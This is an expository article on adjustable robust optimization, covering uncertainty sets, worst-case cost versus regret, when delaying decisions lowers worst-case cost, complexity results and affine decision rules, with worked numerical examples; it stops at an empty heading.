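# Adjustable robust optimization: planning for the worst case while leaving some decisions until more is known

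## Robust optimization and the assumption that everything is decided at once

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for planning with data that isn't known exactly. The planner describes the unknown data by a set of possible values, without assigning them probabilities, and looks for the cheapest plan that works for every value in the set. In the original form of the method, the planner fixes every decision before learning any of the data. In adjustable robust optimization, which dates from 2004, the planner fixes only some decisions in advance and lets the rest depend on what they learn later.

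### A linear program and its fragile optimum

Much of the theory concerns linear programs. A linear program asks for the numbers that minimize a linear cost while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Suppose a hospital needs 100 oxygen cylinders for the coming week. Supplier A charges 2 per cylinder but has only 60 of them; supplier B charges 3 and has plenty. If the hospital orders x₁ cylinders from A and x₂ from B, its problem is

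minimize 2x₁ + 3x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 100, x₁ ≤ 60, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

The answer is 60 from A and 40 from B, at a cost of 240. The quantities x₁ and x₂ are the decision variables, and the given numbers (2, 3, 100 and 60) are the data.

The optimal order is exactly 100 cylinders, because a spare one costs 3 and has no value in the program. If the true need is 101, the plan fails. Optimal solutions of linear programs normally meet some of their constraints with no slack, so small errors in the data can lead to large violations. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) describes a study of 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01% in the coefficients that looked imprecise could make the optimal solution violate some constraint by more than 50%. One constraint of a problem named PILOT4 has coefficients such as −15.79081,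 which nobody could have measured to seven digits. With errors of 0.1%, the usual optimal solution can violate that constraint by 450% of its right-hand side in the worst case. Random errors of the same size break the constraint half the time, and the average violation is 125%.

At the 0.1% error level, solutions that tolerate every possible error worsened the objective value by less than 1% on every NETLIB problem.

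### Uncertainty sets and the static robust problem

Let the hospital's need now be 100 + 20ζ₁ + 20ζ₂, where ζ₁ and ζ₂ measure how far demand surges in two wards, from 0 (no surge) to 1 (20 extra cylinders). The vector ζ = (ζ₁, ζ₂) is the uncertain data. The uncertainty set Z contains the values of ζ against which the plan must hold, and the planner has to choose it. Three shapes come up again and again:

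- A box, 0 ≤ ζ₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ ζ₂ ≤ 1, is a square. Both wards may surge fully at once.
- A budgeted set is the same square with the extra condition ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≤ Γ. With Γ = 1.5 it is a square with one corner cut off.
- A simplex, ζ₁ ≥ 0, ζ₂ ≥ 0 and ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≤ 1, is a triangle. One ward may surge fully, or the two may share a surge of the same total size.

In *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) explain the budget through an imaginary adversary who wants to make the plan expensive and has Γ units of attack to spread over the unknowns. The adversary can do nothing when Γ = 0, and the set is the full box when Γ equals the number of unknowns. If the data can err in either direction, the budget limits the sum of the absolute deviations. With two unknowns, this sum is |ζ₁| + |ζ₂| and the set is a diamond or an octagon.

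A static robust solution fixes x₁ and x₂ now and must cover the need whatever value ζ takes in Z. Supplier A is still cheaper but runs out at 60, so B supplies the rest.

| Uncertainty set | Largest possible need | Cost of the static plan |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty (ζ = 0) | 100 | 240 |
| Simplex | 120 | 300 |
| Budgeted, Γ = 1.5 | 130 | 330 |
| Box | 140 | 360 |

Enlarging the uncertainty set Z can never make the best plan cheaper. Any plan that works for every case in the larger set also works for every case in the smaller one, so enlarging Z can only rule plans out.

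Using the box instead of the simplex need not make the plan more expensive, though. Suppose the two wards cannot share cylinders, so each needs its own reserve, with r₁ ≥ 20ζ₁ and r₂ ≥ 20ζ₂. Over the simplex, the wards together never need more than 20 extra cylinders, but a static plan must buy 40 because either ward might surge. The box also requires 40. Nemirovski (2012) gives an example of this form in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*. He calls it counter-intuitive that, when each unknown sits in its own constraint, a static plan gets no benefit from knowing that the unknowns cannot all be bad together. He adds that the intuition that this knowledge should help becomes valid once some decisions can adjust to the data.

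In general form, the static robust problem is

minimize over x the largest value of c(ζ)ᵀx over ζ in Z, subject to A(ζ)x ≤ b(ζ) for every ζ in Z.

Robust optimization minimizes the guaranteed cost, which the true cost cannot exceed as long as ζ lies in Z. An uncertain cost can be written as a constraint like any other by adding a variable t, minimizing t, and requiring c(ζ)ᵀx ≤ t for every ζ in Z.

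"For every ζ in Z" stands for infinitely many inequalities, which looks hopeless for a computer. The hospital with the budgeted set shows the way out. Multiply the budget condition ζ₁ + ζ₂ ≤ 1.5 by 20, and it follows that the surge 20ζ₁ + 20ζ₂ is never more than 30. The single inequality x₁ + x₂ ≥ 130 therefore replaces all the others. In larger problems the right multipliers depend on the plan, so the solver looks for both together. Take a constraint (a + Rζ)ᵀx ≤ b that must hold whenever Dζ ≤ h. It does so exactly when there are multipliers w ≥ 0 with

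Dᵀw = Rᵀx and aᵀx + hᵀw ≤ b.

These conditions are linear in x and w, so the robust version of a linear program is again a linear program, only somewhat bigger. By linear programming duality, the best multipliers give the exact worst case, not just an upper bound on it. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) derives similar results for sets of other shapes. For a ball-shaped set, the safety margin becomes the Euclidean length of the vector Rᵀx, and the problem is no longer linear but can still be solved efficiently.

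The choice of set matters more when a constraint contains many unknowns. Bertsimas and Sim (2001) introduced the budget Γ in *The Price of Robustness* and tested it on loading cargo from 200 candidate items, each with a weight uncertain by 10%. The best load was worth 5,592 when the uncertainty was ignored and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. A budget of Γ = 36.8 reduced the value by only 1.54% and kept the chance of overloading to at most 0.57%, provided that the errors are independent and symmetric. On PILOT4, with errors of up to 2%, the budget hardly helped. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%, and accepting a violation probability of about 2% still worsened it by 6.9%. No constraint in that problem has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, too few for good and bad errors to cancel out reliably.

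How to choose the set is less settled. Fairbrother and colleagues write that after more than twenty years of work on budgeted sets, researchers still largely lacked a principled way to build one from data. Their own method starts from a list of observed cost vectors. It measures the factor α by which the data must be scaled up to dominate the budgeted set, and the factor β by which the budgeted set must be scaled up to dominate the data. A plan made with the budgeted set then has a worst-case cost over the observed data of at most αβ times the best possible. In their two-dimensional example, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the guarantee is a factor of 1.56. This guarantee covers only the observed data, not cost vectors worse than any on record.

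### Worst-case cost and regret

Guaranteed cost is one way to rank plans under uncertainty, and regret is the main rival. Write f(x, ζ) for the cost of plan x when the data turn out to be ζ. The worst-case cost of x is the largest f(x, ζ) over Z. The regret of x at ζ is

f(x, ζ) − min over x′ of f(x′, ζ),

the extra amount paid compared with the best plan that someone who knew ζ could have made. A planner who goes by regret picks the plan whose largest regret over Z is smallest.

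The two criteria can disagree even in a small problem, such as the hospital's choice between two supply contracts for a week that may be quiet or busy.

| | Quiet week | Busy week | Worst-case cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate contract | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Metered contract | 200 | 320 | 320 | 20 |

The metered contract is cheaper in a quiet week, so the flat rate has a regret of 100 there. In a busy week the flat rate is cheaper, and the metered contract has a regret of 20. The flat rate therefore has the lower worst-case cost, while the metered contract has the lower maximum regret. If the hospital has 310 to spend and cannot borrow, choosing by regret is a mistake. If it can absorb an extra 20 in a busy week, the flat rate seems too cautious, because it costs 100 more in a quiet one.

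Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, trace the worst-case criterion to Abraham Wald in 1945 and regret to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 because Wald's rule seemed too conservative. They criticize both. A worst-case guarantee is not very informative if the uncertainty set has to be very large. Regret gives a missed bargain the same weight as a disaster, and it can lead to plans that protect less than trusting the forecast would. In their example of siting a service hub, the location with the smallest maximal regret had a higher worst-case cost than the location chosen from the forecast alone, whatever size of forecast error they allowed.

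That does not always happen. In a test problem from *An Adaptive Three-Stage Algorithm For Solving Adjustable Min-Max-Regret Problems* (2024), the regret plan had a worst-case cost of 3,717, against 3,709 for the worst-case plan, and did better on both the expected data and maximal regret. These are single instances, so it is sensible to compute both plans where possible. Often it isn't possible, because minimizing the largest regret is in general intractable even when the underlying problem is a linear program, as Kurtz and van Parys note, whereas the worst-case version stays easy.

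Regret also suits problems where the unknown is someone's preferences. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020) applies it to a preference-learning problem, where the aim is to recommend the policy for allocating donated kidneys with the smallest worst-case regret.

### The assumption that adjustable robust optimization drops

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, point out that the static model rests on three tacit assumptions:

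1. Every decision is a here-and-now decision, which must get its numerical value before the data reveal themselves.
2. The constraints are hard, so that the planner cannot tolerate even a small violation.
3. The data lie in a set Z that the planner can specify, and the planner answers for the consequences only when the data fall inside it.

If all three assumptions hold, the static robust problem is almost the only reasonable way to interpret "a plan that is safe against the data". Adjustable robust optimization keeps the hard constraints and the set Z but drops the assumption that every decision is made before the data are known.

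That assumption is often false. A shop that reorders stock every month will know January's sales when it places the order for February. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call such a choice a wait-and-see decision. They also mention a less obvious case, variables that are not decisions at all. To put an absolute value |z| into a linear program, for example, a modeler adds a variable y with y ≥ z and y ≥ −z. If z depends on uncertain data, the static model forces y to take the same value for every possible outcome of the data, even though nobody has to commit to y in advance. This makes the static plan more cautious than it needs to be.

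Stochastic programming, which is older than robust optimization, already let some decisions wait for information. It treats the data as random and typically minimizes the expected cost. *Linear Programming under Uncertainty* (Dantzig, 1955) divided activities into stages. Only the first-stage quantities have to be set at the start, because the later ones depend on demands that occur in between. Robust optimization began without such stages and added them about half a century after Dantzig's paper.

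Stochastic programming needs probabilities. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski argue that it is less conservative than the robust approach only if the data really are random, the planner can identify their distribution, and a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable. On the last condition, they note that someone who plays a weekly lottery for decades can rely on averages, but each person goes through the "pension fund lottery" only once. They still regard the two approaches as complementary. Gorissen and colleagues go a little further and recommend stochastic optimization when the distribution is known and the resulting problem is solvable.

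The robust approach goes back to Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). In his model, each column of the constraint matrix may be anywhere in a convex set, and the safe plan is computed with every coefficient at its own worst value, which makes it very cautious. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski know of only two further publications in the next two decades. Work resumed around 1997, when Kouvelis and Yu studied discrete problems while El Ghaoui and his coauthors, and separately Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), developed the theory for convex ones. Ellipsoidal sets made the plans less cautious by leaving out the corners where all the coefficients are at their worst values together, and the budgeted sets of Bertsimas and Sim did the same while keeping the problem linear. These models all fixed every decision in advance.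 *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, by Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), then split the variables into non-adjustable ones, which the planner must set before the data are known, and adjustable ones, which can wait until afterwards.

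## How waiting lowers the worst-case cost, and when it does not

Split the decisions into x, which the planner must fix now, and y, which can wait until the planner knows the data ζ. Write F(x, y, ζ) for the cost, and count it as infinite if the decisions violate a constraint under ζ. The two problems are then

static: min over x, min over y, max over ζ in Z of F(x, y, ζ)

adjustable: min over x, max over ζ in Z, min over y of F(x, y, ζ).

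The static and adjustable robust problems differ only in the order of the last two steps. In the static problem, the planner commits to y, and then an imaginary adversary picks the ζ that makes y cost the most. In the adjustable problem, the adversary picks ζ first and the planner then chooses y. Waiting can never raise the worst-case cost, because the planner can still use the static y for every ζ. It lowers that cost if no single y does well enough against every ζ.

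In a second form of the adjustable problem, the planner chooses x together with a decision rule y(ζ) that gives a response to every possible ζ. The best rule picks the lowest-cost y for each ζ, so both forms have the same optimal cost.

### Supplying m cities

A supplier serves m cities. City i will need an amount dᵢ ≥ 0, and the demands add up to at most 1. Each unit costs 1, so the supplier wants to minimize the total cost y₁ + … + yₘ, where yᵢ is the amount supplied to city i and must be at least dᵢ.

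Any one city may need the whole unit, so a static plan must send at least 1 to each of the m cities and costs at least m. A supplier who waits until demand is known can send exactly yᵢ = dᵢ and never pays more than 1. With 50 cities, the static plan costs at least 50 times as much.

Without the cap on the total, each demand can range independently from 0 to 1. The static plan still costs m, but waiting no longer lowers the worst-case cost, because all the cities may need a full unit at once. The supplier then pays m however late it decides.

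Usually the planner still has to fix something in advance. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two warehouses and two stores. Bringing a unit to a warehouse costs 100, and shipping it to a store costs 200. Warehouse 1 can serve either store, but warehouse 2 can serve only store 2. Each store may need up to 1 unit, but their combined demand is at most 1.5. Under a static plan, the planner brings in and ships 2 units, at a total cost of 600.

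If the shipments can wait, 1 unit in warehouse 1 and half a unit in warehouse 2 are enough. When store 2 needs a full unit, it gets half from each warehouse, which leaves half a unit in warehouse 1 for store 1, and store 1 cannot need more than that. The worst-case cost falls to 450, made up of 150 for the stock and 300 for the shipping.

In the same example, waiting saves nothing if store 2 always needs between 0.5 and 0.75 units more than store 1. Store 1 then never needs more than 0.5 units, so the static plan costs only 450. The adjustable plan also costs 450, because store 1 can need 0.5 units when store 2 needs 1.

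When the unknowns are demands to cover, as with the hospital wards that could not share cylinders, a static plan has the same worst-case cost if Z is replaced by the smallest box containing Z. Waiting can therefore lower the worst-case cost only if the largest demands cannot all occur together.

### The information base

With more than two stages, the planner chooses y₁, learns ζ₁, chooses y₂, learns ζ₂, and so on. The lecture notes *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* describe this timing with one matrix per decision. Decision yⱼ may be any function of Pⱼζ, where Pⱼ picks out the data the planner knows when choosing yⱼ, called the decision's information base. If Pⱼ is zero, yⱼ is a here-and-now decision. If Pⱼ is the identity matrix, yⱼ may depend on all the data. The shop that reorders every month is between these two cases, since its order for month t may depend on sales up to month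 t − 1, or on fewer months if the sales figures arrive late.

Small differences in timing can matter a lot. Suppose the supplier serves the m cities one after another, and total demand is again at most 1.

| What the supplier knows when serving city i | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | m |
| The demands of cities 1 to i − 1 | m |
| The demands of cities 1 to i | 1 |

In the middle row, the supplier has to send city i everything that the earlier cities did not need, because city i might need all of it. If no city needs anything, every city gets a full unit and the supplier pays m, so the information does not lower the worst-case cost. It can still lower the cost in other cases. If city 1 needs the whole unit, the supplier sends nothing to the others and pays 1, instead of the m it would have paid under the static plan.

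An information base that depends on the planner's own decisions is harder to handle. The lecture notes give the example of a building project in which the firm can pay to shorten a job and would like to decide whether to do so just before the job starts. What it knows at that moment depends on which other jobs have finished, and therefore on luck and its own earlier spending. As a compromise, the notes suggest basing the decision about a job only on the durations of jobs that must finish before it can start, since the firm is certain to know those in time. This ignores some information the firm might have, but the matrices Pⱼ no longer depend on the plan.

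### Variables that only keep the books

The extra variable that replaces an absolute value is a bookkeeping variable ("analysis variable" in the lecture notes). Such variables may depend on all the data, including data that arrive after the last real decision.

Suppose a firm is out of stock and owes a penalty of 1 for each unit of unmet demand. Total demand is 1, of which ζ is in the north and 1 − ζ in the south, so the penalty is always 1. In a linear program, a modeler might write the penalty as y₁ + y₂, with y₁ ≥ ζ and y₂ ≥ 1 − ζ. If ζ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the modeler treats y₁ and y₂ as static, both have to equal 1, and the computed penalty is 2. Letting y₁ and y₂ depend on ζ brings the computed penalty back to 1, although the firm does nothing differently.

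In the inventory model of the lecture notes, the orders are the only real decisions. The stock levels, the backlogs and the bounds on their costs are all bookkeeping. The model also contains the equation

stock at the end of month t = stock at the end of month t − 1 + order − demand,

which no fixed stock levels can satisfy for two different demands. Marandi and den Hertog (2017), in *When are static and adjustable robust optimization problems with constraint-wise uncertainty equivalent?*, note that the usual remedy is to use such equations to eliminate variables, which quietly turns the eliminated variables into functions of the data. When a modeler reports a gain from adjustability, it is therefore worth checking how much comes from acting later and how much from better bookkeeping.

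### A static cost that grows without limit

With two variables and one unknown number, the gap between the two costs can already be as large as one likes. The lecture notes consider the problem

minimize x₁ subject to x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1, x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0,

where ζ lies between 0 and some ρ < 1. The planner fixes x₁ now, and x₂ can wait.

If x₂ must also be fixed, the first constraint is tightest at ζ = ρ and requires x₂ ≥ ½ρx₁ + 1. The second is tightest at ζ = 0 and requires x₁ ≥ 2x₂. Together they give x₁ ≥ ρx₁ + 2, so the static optimum is 2/(1 − ρ).

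If x₂ can wait, the best choice is the smallest value that the first constraint allows, x₂ = ½ζx₁ + 1. Substituting this into the second constraint gives

x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)(½ζx₁ + 1), or x₁ ≥ 2(2 − ζ) / (1 + (1 − ζ)²).

The right-hand side is largest at ζ = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, where it equals 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The adjustable optimum therefore never exceeds 1 + √2, however close ρ is to 1.

| ρ | Static optimum | Adjustable optimum |
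|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2.414 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 2.414 |

The static plan has a high worst-case cost because it guards against ζ = ρ in one constraint and ζ = 0 in the other, even though ζ cannot take both values at once. If the two constraints had separate unknowns, each ranging from 0 to ρ, both values could occur together, and the adjustable optimum would also be 2/(1 − ρ).

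### When waiting gains nothing

This last observation holds much more generally. Uncertainty is constraint-wise if the data split into blocks ζ⁰, ζ¹, …, ζᵐ, where ζ⁰ affects only the cost, ζⁱ affects only constraint i, and each block ranges over its own set Zᵢ whatever values the other blocks take. The free-ranging city demands are an example, since dᵢ appears only in the constraint for city i and its range does not depend on the other demands.

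The lecture notes prove the following theorem for linear programs whose data are affine in ζ. Suppose that

- the uncertainty is constraint-wise,
- every Zᵢ is convex and compact (closed and bounded), and
- some convex compact set X contains every plan that is feasible for at least one ζ in Z.

Then the static and the adjustable problem have the same optimal cost.

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that a planner who waits can always keep the cost within some limit t, but that no fixed plan can. The condition "the cost is at most t" becomes an extra constraint, numbered 0.

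1. Every plan in X fails in some case, so there is a constraint i and a value of ζⁱ that break it. By continuity, the same value also breaks all plans close to it.
2. Because X is compact, a finite list of such threats is enough. Every plan in X violates a constraint by at least some ε > 0 under at least one threat on the list.
3. By von Neumann's minimax lemma, there are nonnegative weights for the threats, adding up to 1, such that the weighted sum of the violations is at least ε for every plan in X. (A constraint that holds with room to spare counts as a negative violation.)
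4. For each constraint, average the threats against it using these weights. The average lies in Zᵢ because Zᵢ is convex. Putting the averages for all the constraints together gives a single data vector, which lies in Z because the blocks vary independently.
5. Under this one data vector the weighted sum of the violations is still at least ε. Every plan therefore breaks some constraint, and even a planner who knew the data in advance could not keep the cost within t.

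The city example shows where the argument relies on independence. The worst case for each city is a demand of 1, so combining the worst cases gives a demand of 1 in every city at once. This is possible when the demands vary independently, but not when total demand cannot exceed 1, in which case the argument fails at step 4.

The lecture notes call the condition on X purely technical, since it holds whenever every variable has finite upper and lower bounds, but the theorem can fail without it. One example has the single constraint ζ₁y ≥ ζ₂, where (ζ₁, ζ₂) ranges over the disc of radius 1 around (1, 0) and y is unbounded. A planner who waits can always choose y = ζ₂/ζ₁ (at the origin any y will do). But this ratio grows without limit as (ζ₁, ζ₂) approaches the origin along the upper edge of the disc, so no fixed y satisfies the constraint throughout the disc. Marandi and den Hertog show that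 with fixed recourse (the coefficients of the wait-and-see decisions are known), it is enough for Z to be compact.

Convexity is the condition more likely to fail in practice. Suppose a firm has to send one load either by road, which costs ζ, or by rail, which costs 1 − ζ. Only the cost is uncertain, so the uncertainty is constraint-wise.

| | Static worst-case cost | Worst-case cost with waiting |
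|---|---|---|
| Load can be split, ζ anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Load cannot be split, ζ anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Load can be split, ζ either 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row, sending half the load each way guarantees a cost of 0.5, and waiting cannot improve on that because both routes may cost 0.5. If the load cannot be split, waiting halves the worst-case cost. In the bottom row, the uncertainty set is not convex. Adding the values between 0 and 1 leaves the static cost unchanged but raises the cost with waiting from 0 to 0.5. *On the Complexity of Robust Multi-Stage Problems in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2022) states more generally that replacing an uncertainty set with its convex hull does not affect the one-stage problem but can change a two-stage problem.

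Marandi and den Hertog extend the theorem from linear problems to nonlinear ones whose cost and constraint functions are convex in y and concave in ζ. They also show that when only some of the unknowns are constraint-wise, there is, under similar conditions, an optimal rule that depends only on the others. Suppose the m cities share a total demand of at most 1, and each city's shipment may also lose up to 0.1 units in transit, independently of the others. The worst-case cost is 1 + 0.1m whether the supplier finds out the losses or simply sends dᵢ + 0.1 to each city i.

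Marandi and den Hertog stress that the theorem concerns only the worst case. When demands range freely, the supplier who waits pays d₁ + … + dₘ, which is usually well below m, while the static plan always costs m. But a static plan lets all the preparations start at once. If the two plans have the same guaranteed cost, the choice depends on how much cases other than the worst one matter.

### How large the gain can be

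The theorem also limits how much waiting can save when the data are not constraint-wise. Suppose the unknowns are nonnegative demands to cover, all costs are nonnegative, and doubling every quantity in a plan doubles both the demand it covers and its cost. The static plan for Z then costs as much as the static plan for the smallest box containing Z. Demands in a box that starts at zero are constraint-wise, so waiting gains nothing there.

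The box fits inside Z once it is shrunk by some factor s. An adjustable plan for Z also handles the shrunken box, and scaling that plan up by 1/s makes it handle the full box. The static plan therefore costs at most 1/s times as much as the adjustable plan. For the m cities with a capped total, s = 1/m, so the static plan costs at most m times as much, and in the example it costs exactly that. For the two stores that together need at most 1.5 units, s = 0.75 and the adjustable plan costs 450, so the limit is 450/0.75 = 600, which is what the static plan costs. Bertsimas and colleagues use such shrinkage factors to bound the gains from coupling and from adaptability.

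The shape of Z therefore matters a lot. According to *Beyond Worst-case* (2017), the static plan can be worse by a factor proportional to m for general convex sets, but it does well if the set is close to symmetric around a center. In the demand-covering problems above, if Z is symmetric around c, then for every demand vector ζ in Z, the mirror image 2c − ζ is also in Z. Demands cannot be negative, so ζ is at most 2c in every component. Doubling the plan that serves c therefore covers every demand vector in Z, at no more than twice the adjustable cost. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes a result by Bertsimas and Goyal with the same factor of two, for a two-stage problem that minimizes expected cost under a symmetric distribution.

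### Why the exact problem is hard

Unlike a static plan, which is a list of numbers, an adjustable plan contains functions, and a general function of many variables has no obvious representation in a computer. Restricting the functions to polynomials does not help much if they need to be flexible, since a single polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables has about 30 million coefficients. Dynamic programming, which works backward from the last stage, can sometimes find the best functions exactly, but it requires problems with a special structure, and the work grows very quickly with the number of quantities it has to track.

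With two stages, the planner can wait for ζ and then solve an ordinary linear program for y. But to choose x, the planner has to know its worst-case cost, and finding the worst ζ can itself be intractable. If the recourse is fixed and the costs are known, the cost of the cheapest response is convex in ζ. Its maximum is therefore at a corner of the uncertainty set, and a box with n unknowns has 2ⁿ corners.

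Ben-Tal and Nemirovski illustrate the difficulty with a sum of absolute values and MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Their printed example gives each term |aᵢᵀx − bᵢ| its own unknown bᵢ between −1 and 1. That version is easy because the worst case of each term is |aᵢᵀx| + 1 regardless of the others, but the problem becomes hard when the terms share unknowns.

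This can be seen in a network where each node i has an unknown value ζᵢ between −1 and 1. Each link between nodes i and j has a bookkeeping variable yᵢⱼ, with yᵢⱼ ≥ ζᵢ − ζⱼ and yᵢⱼ ≥ ζⱼ − ζᵢ. The task is to find the smallest budget that always covers the sum of the yᵢⱼ.

In the static version every yᵢⱼ must be 2, so the answer is twice the number of links. In the adjustable version yᵢⱼ = |ζᵢ − ζⱼ|, and the adversary does best by setting every ζᵢ to 1 or −1. This divides the nodes into two groups, and each link between the groups adds 2 to the sum, so the answer is twice the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, the static budget is 6 and the true worst case is 4. For a large network, finding the true worst case means solving MAXCUT, which is NP-hard. Approximating it beyond a certain accuracy is also NP-hard.

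Ben-Tal and Nemirovski knew of only two general cases of uncertain linear programming in which the exact adjustable problem is tractable, and they found neither very interesting. Both cases assume fixed recourse. One is constraint-wise uncertainty, where the static plan is already optimal, and the other is an uncertainty set spanned by a short list of scenarios.

Complexity theory gives a more precise measure of how hard the problem is. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, and coNP contains those where every "no" has one. The polynomial hierarchy extends these classes with higher levels that correspond to longer chains of alternating conditions. A second-level question has the form "is there an X such that for every Y some easily checked condition holds?", and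 the third level adds "there is a Z" after "for every Y". The adjustable problem looks like a third-level question, since it involves deciding whether there is an x such that for every ζ there is a y that keeps the cost within a limit.

Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) classified the different versions by complexity in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming*. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. For bounded problems with uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities, their results include the following.

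| Decisions | Static problem | Two-stage adjustable problem |
|---|---|---|
| All continuous | In P | coNP-complete |
| x discrete, y continuous | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| x and y discrete | NP-complete | Complete for the third level |

The continuous two-stage problem is easier than its form suggests. If no first-stage decision x keeps the cost within a given limit in every scenario, then there is a short list of scenarios for which no single x meets the limit in all of them, and linear programming can check such a list. This check becomes hard when the later decisions are discrete.

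Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026) proved in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* that discrete two-stage problems normally fall at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Earlier proofs dealt with one problem at a time, but the new theorem covers a whole class, including at least 26 classical problems such as knapsack, vertex cover and the traveling salesman problem. In the two-stage traveling salesman problem, the planner buys some roads now at known prices, an adversary then raises the prices of at most Γ of the others, and the planner completes the tour. With k stages, the problem is at level 2k − 1. If the number of stages is part of the input, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

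These results concern the hardest instances, and particular instances may be much easier, but they limit what a general method can achieve. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely, there is no efficient way to translate every discrete two-stage problem into an ordinary integer program. For continuous problems where dynamic programming does not work, the lecture notes had already recommended optimizing over a simple family of rules, even though the planner then cannot fully control how far the result is from the true optimum.

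## Affine decision rules: a constant plus a linear response

An affine decision rule has the form

y(ζ) = q + Pζ,

where q is a vector of base amounts, and each entry of the matrix P says how much one decision changes when one piece of data goes up by a unit. The planner no longer has to find an unknown function, only the numbers in q and P. With n wait-and-see decisions and m pieces of data, there are n + nm of them.

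Setting P = 0 gives a static plan, so the best affine rule never has a higher worst-case cost than the best static plan. Its worst-case cost is also never lower than that of the best adjustable plan, which may use any rule. Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced affine rules to robust optimization in the same 2004 paper that separated adjustable from non-adjustable decisions.

Solving the problem gives q and P, and the planner uses the formula to calculate the later decisions, y, once the data arrive. If a decision must be made before some piece of data is known, the matching entry of P must be zero.

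### Fixed recourse

Suppose a firm will buy y units next month at a price of 3, and y = q + pζ, where ζ is this month's demand. The bill is 3q + 3pζ, which is linear in ζ. If the price also rises with demand and equals 3 + ζ, the bill becomes

(3 + ζ)(q + pζ) = 3q + (q + 3p)ζ + pζ²,

which is quadratic. In general, if the coefficients of y are b + Sζ, multiplying them by the rule q + Pζ produces the term ζᵀSᵀPζ. Fixed recourse means that S = 0 in every constraint and in the cost, so that this term never appears.

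Fixed recourse holds when only demands are uncertain, because demands are constant terms that no decision multiplies. The condition applies only to wait-and-see decisions, so a here-and-now decision x may have uncertain coefficients, since ζ times a fixed number is still linear in ζ. A planner with one uncertain price can therefore keep the model linear by fixing that purchase in advance, but loses some flexibility.

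### From infinitely many constraints to a linear program

El Housni and Goyal (2018), in *On the Optimality of Affine Policies for Budgeted Uncertainty Sets*, write out the complete linear program for a two-stage problem with m unknown demands ζ. The decisions x cover part of the demand in advance at a cost of cᵀx, and the decisions y cover the rest later at a cost of gᵀy. The problem is to

minimize cᵀx + t subject to gᵀy(ζ) ≤ t, Ax + By(ζ) ≥ ζ and y(ζ) ≥ 0 for every ζ in Z.

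The uncertainty set Z contains all ζ ≥ 0 with Dζ ≤ h, where D has L rows. The constraint on the later cost turns into finitely many inequalities in four steps:

1. Substitute the rule: gᵀq + (Pᵀg)ᵀζ ≤ t for every ζ in Z.
2. Keep only the worst case: gᵀq + max{(Pᵀg)ᵀζ : Dζ ≤ h, ζ ≥ 0} ≤ t.
3. Replace the maximum by its dual: gᵀq + min{hᵀv : Dᵀv ≥ Pᵀg, v ≥ 0} ≤ t.
4. Drop the minimum: gᵀq + hᵀv ≤ t, Dᵀv ≥ Pᵀg, v ≥ 0.

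Step 3 is safe because, for any ζ in Z and any v that satisfies the conditions, (Pᵀg)ᵀζ ≤ (Dᵀv)ᵀζ = vᵀDζ ≤ vᵀh, so hᵀv is an upper bound on the worst case. As in the static problem, the v that minimizes hᵀv makes the bound exact. Step 4 works because the minimum is small enough exactly when some v makes hᵀv small enough, so the solver can choose v together with q and P. The resulting problem no longer contains the unknown data ζ, and no two of its variables are multiplied together.

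The other constraints go through the same steps, each with its own vector of multipliers. With these vectors as the columns of two matrices V and U, the result is

Ax + Bq ≥ Vᵀh, VᵀD ≥ I − BP, V ≥ 0 for the demands, and

q ≥ Uᵀh, UᵀD ≥ −P, U ≥ 0 for the condition y(ζ) ≥ 0.

The original problem has 1 + m + n constraints that must hold for every ζ. Each of them becomes one inequality plus one more for every unknown demand, and brings in L multipliers. Leaving aside x and the sign conditions, the finite program has

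- 1 + n + nm unknowns for t, q and P,
- L(1 + m + n) multipliers, and
- (1 + m)(1 + m + n) inequalities.

Suppose there are 100 demands, each between 0 and 1, with a budget on their sum, and 100 wait-and-see decisions. Then L is 101, and the problem has 10,101 unknowns for t, q and P, 20,301 multipliers and 20,301 inequalities. A linear programming solver can easily handle a problem of this size.

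Gorissen and colleagues also describe an adversarial method that handles the infinitely many constraints without duality. It solves the problem for a short list of scenarios, searches Z for the scenario that violates the constraints most, adds it to the list and solves again. They report that the method often finishes after a few rounds and can be faster than solving the dual program, even when Z is polyhedral.

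### The two-city case

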